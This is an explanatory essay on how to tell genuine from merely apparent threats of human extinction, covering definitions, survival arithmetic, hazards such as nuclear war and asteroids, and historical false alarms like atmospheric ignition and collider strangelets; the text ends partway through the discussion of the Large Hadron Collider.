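# Genuine and merely apparent threats of human extinction, and how to tell them apart

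## What makes a threat to humanity existential, and what makes it genuine?

A threat to human survival is anything that could kill every human being. People have at various times named asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) as such threats, along with dangers that now look harmless. The idea is fairly recent. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, point out that most scientists denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Scientists did not agree on a mechanism that could annihilate humanity, apart from the slow running-down of the universe, until the second half of the twentieth century. A research field on human extinction formed in the early 2000s.

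People usually learn which alarms to heed by trial and error, but as Bostrom (2002) observed in *Existential Risks*, humanity cannot learn from an error that leads to its extinction. Researchers therefore have to separate genuine threats from apparent ones in advance, using argument and indirect evidence, and they quickly go wrong if they define their terms loosely.

### Extinction, global catastrophe, existential catastrophe

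Human extinction is the death of every human being. An asteroid impact could cause it if the dust stopped crops from growing for so long that the last survivors starved. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use this strict definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, so a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. They add that worldwide disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction. Someone who has shown that a danger could bring down governments and markets still has to explain how it would kill the people who depend least on either.

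A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's example is a world war fought with conventional weapons. He calls such risks "endurable", but adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) names three forms: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

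Some sources define "existential" more narrowly. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022) title, "existential risk" covers only human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides of the AI debate treat "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as synonyms, and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction. That would make the debate clearer, but it would leave no term for threats like permanent dictatorship.

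The possibility that other beings will succeed humanity complicates the definition further. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagines humanity evolving over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, so that *Homo sapiens* disappears without anything bad happening. Torres then imagines artificial minds, all copies of one religious extremist, that kill everybody and go on to flourish across the cosmos. Read literally, Bostrom's definition doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth is thriving, though Torres notes that Bostrom himself does count such a case. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains that Ord's "humanity" can also include successors. The simplest fix is to count the killing of every human being as an existential catastrophe, whoever comes afterwards.

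### Judging by the outcome or by the odds

"Permanent" and "potential" both refer to a future that nobody has seen. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore asks whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe because of what actually follows from it (an *ex post* definition) or because of how it changes humanity's prospects at the time (an *ex ante* definition).

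The first way to define an existential catastrophe is by its outcome, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. If a dictatorship seizes the world and looks set to last forever, whether the seizure was an existential catastrophe then depends on whether the regime eventually falls, and nobody living under it can be sure. Greaves also points out that small acts affect which people are later born, so helping a stranger across the road could lead, by a chain of accidents, to a permanent tyranny a century later. The helping would then count as an existential catastrophe, which is a strange use of the term, though Greaves thinks one could accept it because nobody could have foreseen the outcome and nobody should have spent anything on preventing it.

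The *ex ante* definition replaces value with expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. One of Greaves's test cases is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and freedom was assured before the takeover. The takeover then cuts the expected value from 100 to 1, so under the *ex ante* definition it is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if rebels later win. If the definition instead depends on the actual outcome, the takeover has a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe. If it depends on the best future still possible, which is one way to read Ord's "potential", the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, because a free future is still possible.

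Greaves puts the *ex ante* test as an inequality. Let V be the expected value of the future before an event, V₁ the expected value if the event happens, and V₀ the expected value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

V − V₁ > α(V − V₀),

where α is some large fraction; Greaves would accept 90% or 50%. Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent, and it takes its probabilities from the evidence and not from anyone's mood. Otherwise a bad day that left someone gloomy about the future would itself be an existential catastrophe. V₁ must also reflect what the event causes, as opposed to what it reveals. Suppose people discover that the dictatorship they hoped to topple has been unshakeable from the start. Their estimate of the future collapses, but the discovery has destroyed nothing. The takeover did that.

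The choice of definition changes which threats count as existential. If a disaster must rule out the best possible future, any disaster that leaves a slim chance of recovery is excluded. If lowering the odds of that future can be enough, a collapse that leaves survivors a 5% chance of ever rebuilding counts, and people can recognise it as existential at the time. The choice makes almost no difference for extinction, which leaves almost no chance of recovery. Some end to humanity is inevitable because the universe will not stay habitable for ever, so Greaves counts extinction as catastrophic only if it is *premature*.

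### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "X threatens human survival" packs together three claims:

1. X can happen.
2. X would kill everyone.
3. X is likely enough to matter.

A threat is genuine if it could possibly lead to extinction and if, after scrutiny, its probability is still high enough to justify acting on it. It is merely apparent if it alarms people but does not meet all of these conditions.

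Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere in a runaway reaction. Bostrom notes that this was physically impossible, so the threat failed on possibility. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan is possible, but Bostrom judges that it would neither end humanity nor permanently thwart it, so as a threat to the species it fails on lethality. A comet large enough to destroy humanity could arrive this year, but such impacts are so rare that the threat fails on likelihood for that period. Over a hundred million years, it might well be likely enough. People disagree about how probable a threat must be to count as genuine.

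"Would kill everyone" is rarely a plain yes or no, and Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to put numbers on it. A disaster has to start, then become global, then reach everyone, and the probability of extinction from it is the product

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g the probability that it becomes global *given that it has started*, and e the probability that it kills everyone *given that it has become global*. Both g and e are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. With invented figures of 10%, 50% and 1%, p is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Any of the three factors can make p small. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is worldwide from the start, so safety depends on avoiding the impact or surviving the aftermath. The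 same authors remark that most events with some unprecedented feature pose essentially no risk of extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki split the total risk of an existential outcome into two parts. The first is the probability of a specified catastrophe multiplied by the probability that it leads to a permanent loss. The second is the probability of a permanent loss without that catastrophe. For instance, people might hand over one decision after another to machines until they could no longer take any of them back, without any disaster occurring. Anyone who leaves out the second part assumes it is zero.

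### What "speculative" means

For many threats, nobody can yet say whether all three claims hold. A threat is speculative when the available evidence neither establishes nor refutes it, so it may turn out to be genuine or merely apparent.

People often confuse unlikely threats with speculative ones. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Calling the claim very unlikely means that there are grounds for giving it a low probability, while calling it speculative means that the evidence does not settle the matter. Mitchell can consistently hold both views, but then the low probability has to rest on something other than direct evidence, such as a general doubt about claims of that sort.

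Showing that a threat is possible does not establish much, because a great deal is possible. Public debates about new technologies often focus on mere possibilities, as *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* remarks of nanotechnology. It helps to ask which part of a threat is speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki separate mechanisms that people have observed, reasonable extrapolations from them, and the final step to a permanent outcome. For AI, they find evidence for several of the mechanisms but consider the last step the most uncertain.

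A threat can also change category just because people learn more about it. The first atomic bomb test was never going to ignite the atmosphere, but Bostrom argues that it still carried a risk in the subjective sense, because people have to act on their best estimate given what they know. The threat was speculative until someone did the calculations, which showed that it was merely apparent.

### Credences, priors and periods of time

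A credence is the degree of belief a person gives a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is the credence held before considering the evidence. Suppose an astronomer gives a credence of 1% to the claim that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth, then gets a measurement that is ten times as likely if the asteroid will hit as if it will miss. The odds move from 1:99 to 10:99, a credence of about 9%. A colleague who interpreted the measurement the same way but started at 0.01% would end at about 0.1%. Their credences would still differ by a factor of about ninety because their priors were so far apart.

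A probability of extinction means little until someone attaches a period to it. Ord's best-known figure, which gives AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) its headline, is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years. (That is existential catastrophe of every kind, so it is not his figure for extinction.) If the risk were the same each year, the yearly risk r would satisfy

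1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 1/6,

which makes r about 0.18%, or roughly 1 in 550 a year. In the other direction, a steady risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. It does not reach 100%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. The assumption of a steady risk is a poor one for technologies that are still changing, so a yearly average may describe no actual year.

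### Three kinds of near-certainty

A near-certainty is a probability close to 1, and it is always a near-certainty *of* something. In arguments about extinction it may be any of these:

- that the disaster will happen (there will be another influenza epidemic);
- that it would kill everyone if it happened (an impact that melted the whole surface of the Earth would leave no survivors);
- that it will not happen (no nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere).

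John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly said he was "absolutely certain" both that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. These beliefs need different evidence. The chance of a war depends on politics, weapons and the risk of accidents, while the chance that it would kill everyone depends on what it would do to the climate and the food supply, and on how widely people are scattered. If von Neumann had been 90% sure of a war, and 90% sure that a war would kill everyone, his probability of extinction from nuclear war would have been 81%. If he had still been 90% sure of a war but thought it only 5% likely to kill everyone, the figure would have been 4.5%.

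## Which disasters could kill everyone?

To cause human extinction, a disaster must reach every human population, kill or starve nearly everyone in each one, and stop the survivors from recovering. Even a war or plague that is certain to come can leave billions of people alive. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on which disasters could meet these conditions, and adds that people would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

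Few disasters could kill everyone, because people live in many places and in different ways. A disease that killed everyone it infected would not cause extinction if it never reached one well-populated island. A famine on every continent would not cause extinction either if fishing villages in the far south still had enough food.

### The arithmetic of survival

Percentages hide how far "almost everyone" is from "everyone". There are about 8.2 billion people. A disaster that kills 99% of them leaves 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. One that kills 99.99% leaves 820,000. To leave fewer than 5,000, it has to kill

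1 − 5,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99994%.

The figure of 5,000 comes from conservation biology. A minimum viable population is the smallest that has a given probability of surviving for a given period. According to *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, biologists without better data often use the "50/500 rule": an effective population of 50 to avoid inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to last in the long term. Effective size counts the individuals in an idealised breeding population. It averages about a tenth of the real headcount, so an effective population of 500 corresponds to roughly 5,000 individuals. Estimated minimums for 102 vertebrate populations had a mean of 7,316 adults and a median of 5,816. The model of Neanderthal extinction in *Living on the edge* counts any population under 5,000 as extinct.

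Evidence about living people points to much lower numbers. According to *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, 128 Amazonian populations that survived contact with outsiders fell to a median low of 108 people, and a few apparently recovered from fewer than ten. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations in which a group of more than 98 could reasonably last for many generations. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because the Amazonian sample leaves out every group that died out on contact, and the simulations did not test whether so few people could do all the work that survival requires.

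*Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first of these problems by counting failures as well as successes. It followed 141 bird and mammal species that had dropped below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950. By 2025, 33 species had recovered to at least 100, 39 were extinct and the rest were still below 100. Of the 51 species that conservationists directly assisted, 31 recovered, compared with 2 of the other 90, though the assistance may not have caused the difference. Human survivors would have no outside conservationists, but they could plan for themselves in ways that other animals cannot.

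Estimates of the minimum therefore run from about 100 people to more than 7,000. The difference barely changes how deadly the disaster must be. It has to kill 99.99991% of humanity by the highest estimate and 99.999999% by the lowest.

### Why scattered survivors are hard to kill

Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation, puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people. She thinks extinction would be "fairly unlikely" even after a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity, wrecked infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate. Her reasoning depends on the survivors being scattered. If there are n groups, each with a probability q of dying out, and the fate of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all of them die out is

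qⁿ.

Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction rises to 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90%, the most she would accept, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

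The weak point is the assumption that each group survives or dies independently of the others, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group at once, such as harvests failing everywhere for longer than anyone's food lasts, then extinction is at least 5% likely, however many groups there are. Anyone trying to show that a disaster could kill all the survivors should look for a cause that they all share.

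Survivors would have some skills and supplies to start with. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and that leftover food and equipment would give survivors time to learn. But the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, though well supplied, died in an Arctic where the Inuit lived well, because they did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. That is well above her estimate of the minimum viable population, because small groups would still face bad harvests, storms and disease. She describes the work as a first step, and its probabilities are judgements.

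### Six hazards side by side

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, and the research organisation RAND carried it out. RAND's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covered six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood, according to Willis and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
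| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Good on near-term temperatures, weak on tipping points |
| Pandemic | Human behaviour raises it; science may reduce the severity | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered agents |
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, limited on global effects |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | One about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
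| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues name human extinction as a possible consequence of only two of the six disasters they assess, nuclear war and a large impact. For AI, their summary lists human disempowerment. RAND researchers have since examined AI in a separate study. Willis and colleagues expect the risk from volcanoes and impacts to stay level or fall over the next decade. They expect human activity to increase most of the other risks, but they are too uncertain about AI to say how much its risk will change.

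### Nuclear war

RAND estimates that nuclear explosions could directly kill hundreds of millions of people, so the argument for extinction depends on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause. The fires would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot and keep it aloft for years while it spread around the planet. The surface would grow dark and cold, and crops would fail even in countries that were not bombed.

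Scientists first modelled the effect of nuclear war on climate in the early 1980s. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that they predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. Biologists then met to consider what such a climate would do to living things. *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, published in *Science* in December 1983, reports their consensus that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded".

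This means only that the biologists could not rule extinction out, and they attached no probability to it. In the same year, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who belonged to the group that introduced nuclear winter, wrote in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" (Sagan, 1983). By that standard, the biologists had found a reason to investigate extinction but had not yet shown that it was a serious prospect.

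Later studies predicted less extreme freezing but kept the basic mechanism. The best-known recent death tolls come from a 2022 model of climate, crops and fisheries. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives its totals as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. In the larger modelled war, 4,400 weapons put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, within a few years the world's crops yield about 90% fewer calories, and food trade stops.

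Even then, the modelled deaths fall far short of extinction. The model covers countries that had a combined population of 6.7 billion in 2010, and roughly a billion of those people are still alive after two years. Australia and New Zealand fare best because wheat still grows there. For fewer than 5,000 people to remain, something else would have to kill 99.9995% of the billion survivors. The model omits several possible causes, including radioactive fallout, stronger ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. It also omits things that would save lives, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and food made from seaweed.

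Other researchers doubt that so much soot would rise so high. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 study that predicts less soot and milder effects. Ross describes a long-running split between university scientists, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, who mostly do not. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal influences their judgement, though he grants that not all their criticisms are dubious. The dispute matters much less for extinction than for whether billions would starve, because even the pessimists' model leaves about a billion survivors.

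The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces how uncertainty builds at each step, from the choice of targets through the fires and smoke to the harvests. The committee did no modelling of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than any current war could involve. It also found that countries would more plausibly use about half their arsenals than all of them. Its baseline for a large war is 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 2022 famine model. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

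In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish estimates a less than 1% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would kill everyone, but warns that much larger arsenals could raise it. The world has about 12,500 warheads now, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Willis and colleagues keep nuclear war on their list because severe ecological damage might follow. These positions are compatible, because a chance below 1% can still be too high to ignore when everyone's life is at stake.

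### Extreme climate change

Warming kills through heat, drought, flood, hunger and disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects it to have a major effect on mortality worldwide but doesn't estimate the number of deaths, which would depend on future emissions and how people adapt. The likely range for warming after carbon dioxide doubles is now 2.5 to 4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less probable than they once seemed.

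The case for extinction relies on feedbacks that push temperatures far beyond that range. A tipping element is a part of the climate system that keeps changing by itself once warming passes a threshold. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment in which 6 of 16 such elements are highly likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C, among them the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Losing those ice sheets would flood coasts over a long period, and people could move inland. It would be more dangerous if low clouds over the oceans broke up. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, this happens at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times today's level, and adds another 8°C. The modellers stress how uncertain this is.

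Warming could cause extinction only if it made every inhabited region unliveable, or ruined food production everywhere, faster than people could move and adapt. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill consider the direct risk very low. Other researchers reply that the worst cases are "dangerously unexplored". That criticism of the research is fair, but a lack of studies is not evidence that the worst cases would kill everyone. Extinction through heat alone looks very improbable on present evidence, and most of the remaining worry is about how warming would affect a world with other problems.

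### Pandemics

The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of humanity. By one estimate, epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population. A disease that killed 90% of people worldwide would still leave 820 million alive.

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. The first condition alone rules out many diseases. If a disease missed one person in 100,000, 82,000 people would survive even if it killed everyone it infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

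Engineered agents are harder to judge, because the history of natural disease is a poor guide to what people might make deliberately. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because existing life might lack defences against them. An organism that infected people, animals and plants could also harm people it never infected, by damaging food supplies.

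Estimates of the risk from engineered diseases vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites biosecurity researchers who judged the likelihood of complete extinction "extremely low" but did not rule it out. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30, though his figure again covers more than extinction, and critics have called it too high. Willis and colleagues found little evidence on which to base such a number. Extinction by engineered disease is therefore a speculative threat by the definitions in the previous section.

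Few people would want to kill everyone, themselves included. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, often cited as an example of apocalyptic intent, carried out nerve-agent attacks and hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, who might have been enough to repopulate the world.

### Supervolcanoes and large asteroids

A very large eruption would cool the Earth's surface, much as a nuclear winter would. It puts sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms acid droplets that reflect sunlight. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption at about 0.0067% a year, or roughly 0.7% a century. They rate knowledge of the worldwide effects as limited, so any estimate of the death toll would be little more than a guess.

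People who argue that a supervolcanic eruption could end humanity usually cite Toba, which erupted in what is now Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Researchers once thought that it nearly wiped people out, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes this unlikely, and that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause extinction. But flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that last for hundreds of thousands of years, probably played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions. One begins every 20 to 30 million years on average.

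Among natural hazards, a large asteroid is the most likely to pass the severity test. The one that struck 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across and is the leading explanation for the end of the dinosaurs. A similar impact today could kill everyone, because darkness and crop failure would affect all the survivors at once, even in scattered groups. Researchers disagree about whether it would. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one who expects some populations to survive, and Ord, who thinks survival is possible but the risk of extinction is high. The risk is lower for objects between 1 and 10 kilometres across, though Ord does not rule out extinction.

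Nuclear war is vastly more probable than a large asteroid impact, but much less likely to kill everyone if it happens. Willis and colleagues expect an object about 3 kilometres wide to hit Earth once in 10 million years, or a 1 in 100,000 chance per century, and astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids. An asteroid impact would rank first among disasters by deadliness alone but near the bottom by likelihood alone.

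### Disasters in combination

Testing hazards one at a time may miss the way extinction would really happen. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers concentrate on single spectacular events and neglect slower, indirect routes to the same end. They express the risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two overlap. Suppose an eruption halves the world's harvests for two years. With full granaries and open trade, the world might go hungry but get through it. If a war had already emptied the granaries and closed the ports, the same eruption could kill billions.

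The fossil record partly supports this argument. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the worst mass extinctions probably involved several stresses that reinforced each other, and the asteroid of 66 million years ago hit a world that volcanic eruptions had already damaged. A civilisation recovering from nuclear war might also be unable to deflect an asteroid.

Even a series of disasters could leave survivors, however. Six disasters in succession, each killing 90% of the people still alive, would leave 8,200 people. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats together. Liu and colleagues could answer that each disaster makes the next one deadlier. That is true, but anyone who proposes a particular combination still has to explain how it would kill the last groups of survivors.

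Rodriguez writes that if a first catastrophe left people alive only in a small area, such as one region of Australia, a single drought or epidemic there could kill them all. The species would have lost the geographical spread that normally protects it. She thinks survivors are extremely unlikely to be so concentrated.

Humanity could also die out slowly after a collapse from which it never recovers. If the survivors had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year (an invented figure), they would have an even chance of being gone within about 700 years, even without another worldwide disaster. Rodriguez's estimates do not cover this case, because she set aside both second catastrophes and centuries of stagnation. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers interacting scenarios of this sort too complex to be given a robust probability.

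## What do past alarms and humanity's survival so far show?

Humanity has survived every asteroid impact, volcanic eruption and epidemic of at least the past 200,000 years. That record limits how high the risk of extinction from natural hazards can plausibly be, including hazards nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

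Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every year, at a rate μ. The probability of surviving for t years is then

e^(−μt).

If μ were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about 6 in 10 million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat a natural risk that high as almost certainly ruled out. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that, but the record doesn't prove it. Longer records give tighter limits. The first three rows of this table are Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' results, and the last row applies the same formula to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons.

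| Survival record | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 81 years (nuclear weapons) | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |

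These figures give the chance of the record if the risk were that high. Working out how likely the risk is to be that high also requires a prior. But a rate that makes the record a one-in-a-million fluke would remain plausible only under a very strange prior.

Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for fossil mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 550,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Modern humans have probably lived through about a dozen supereruptions. If each had had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving twelve would have been 1 in 4,096. Ord's estimate for all natural risks together is about 1 in 10,000 for the next century (reproduced in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*), which is close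 to what the two-million-year record suggests.

The limit holds only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Nobody in the Stone Age could have died in a nuclear war, so surviving the Stone Age is no evidence about nuclear war. The last row of the table shows how little 81 years can establish. For a technology that does not exist yet, t is zero and the formula gives 1 whatever the risk. The survival record therefore contains no information about that risk.

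Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how easily a new danger could exceed the natural limit. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If we suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, even the lower of Kennedy's odds makes the risk of extinction that year 1 in 3,000, more than four times the researchers' most cautious limit for all natural causes combined.

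Some dangers are partly natural and partly new. Air travel, for example, might carry a natural disease to populations that it would once have missed. The limit still helps in judging such dangers, because anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied that risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

People have had to judge each alarm about an entirely new danger on its own evidence. They have done this well in some cases and badly in others.

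### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. The heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, estimated that the probability was very low. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, physicists had strong reasons to expect that the air would not ignite, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

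Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report the following year. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Hot air loses energy mainly as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The three men called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor", and a value below 1 would have meant ignition.

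Where they did not know a value, they assumed a pessimistic one. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as often as their physical size allowed. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, but energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked an experimental basis.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Nitrogen nuclei turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, so nitrogen nuclei move too slowly to overcome their electrical repulsion. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared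 with 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

Opinion therefore rested on comparing the energy gained with the energy lost. The comparison used pessimistic assumptions, and measurements later supported it. The successful first test was weaker evidence, because later bombs were up to a few thousand times as powerful.

The physics in this episode was sound, but the best-known probability attached to it, which still circulates, has no visible source. According to a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off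 the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

### Black holes and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how people began to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this was not credible, but the possibility that it might create strangelets then attracted more attention. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A single strangelet might consume the Earth if it could convert each nucleus it touched into more strange matter.

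Wilczek and three other physicists examined the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, identified four conditions for a disaster:

- strange matter is stable in bulk;
- very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm;
- a collider can produce such a lump;
- the lump has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei.

"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" gives reasons to think each scenario unlikely, and also cites evidence from the Moon. The Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include iron nuclei. About 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there in five billion years, and the Moon is still made of ordinary matter. The plan for RHIC, a particle collider, was about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei.

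Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged a gap in this comparison. The Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC is safe if only gold nuclei produced strangelets, if they did so only at RHIC's energies or above, and if the strangelets emerged at rest. The physicists doubted all three assumptions and relied mainly on theory, because a disaster could happen only if several independent arguments were all wrong.

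They had been less careful at first. Kent shows that an early version of their paper said an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, they removed such remarks and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had already authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of the first version. Kent was not claiming that the collider was dangerous. An upper limit is the largest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, so the real risk may be far smaller, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 is not reassuring by itself.

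The worry returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Physics World reported in 2008 that Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop it starting. A CERN safety group responded that year with *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

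This argument also had a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at enormous speed. A tiny black hole might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole could emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays would therefore not show that a trapped black hole was harmless.

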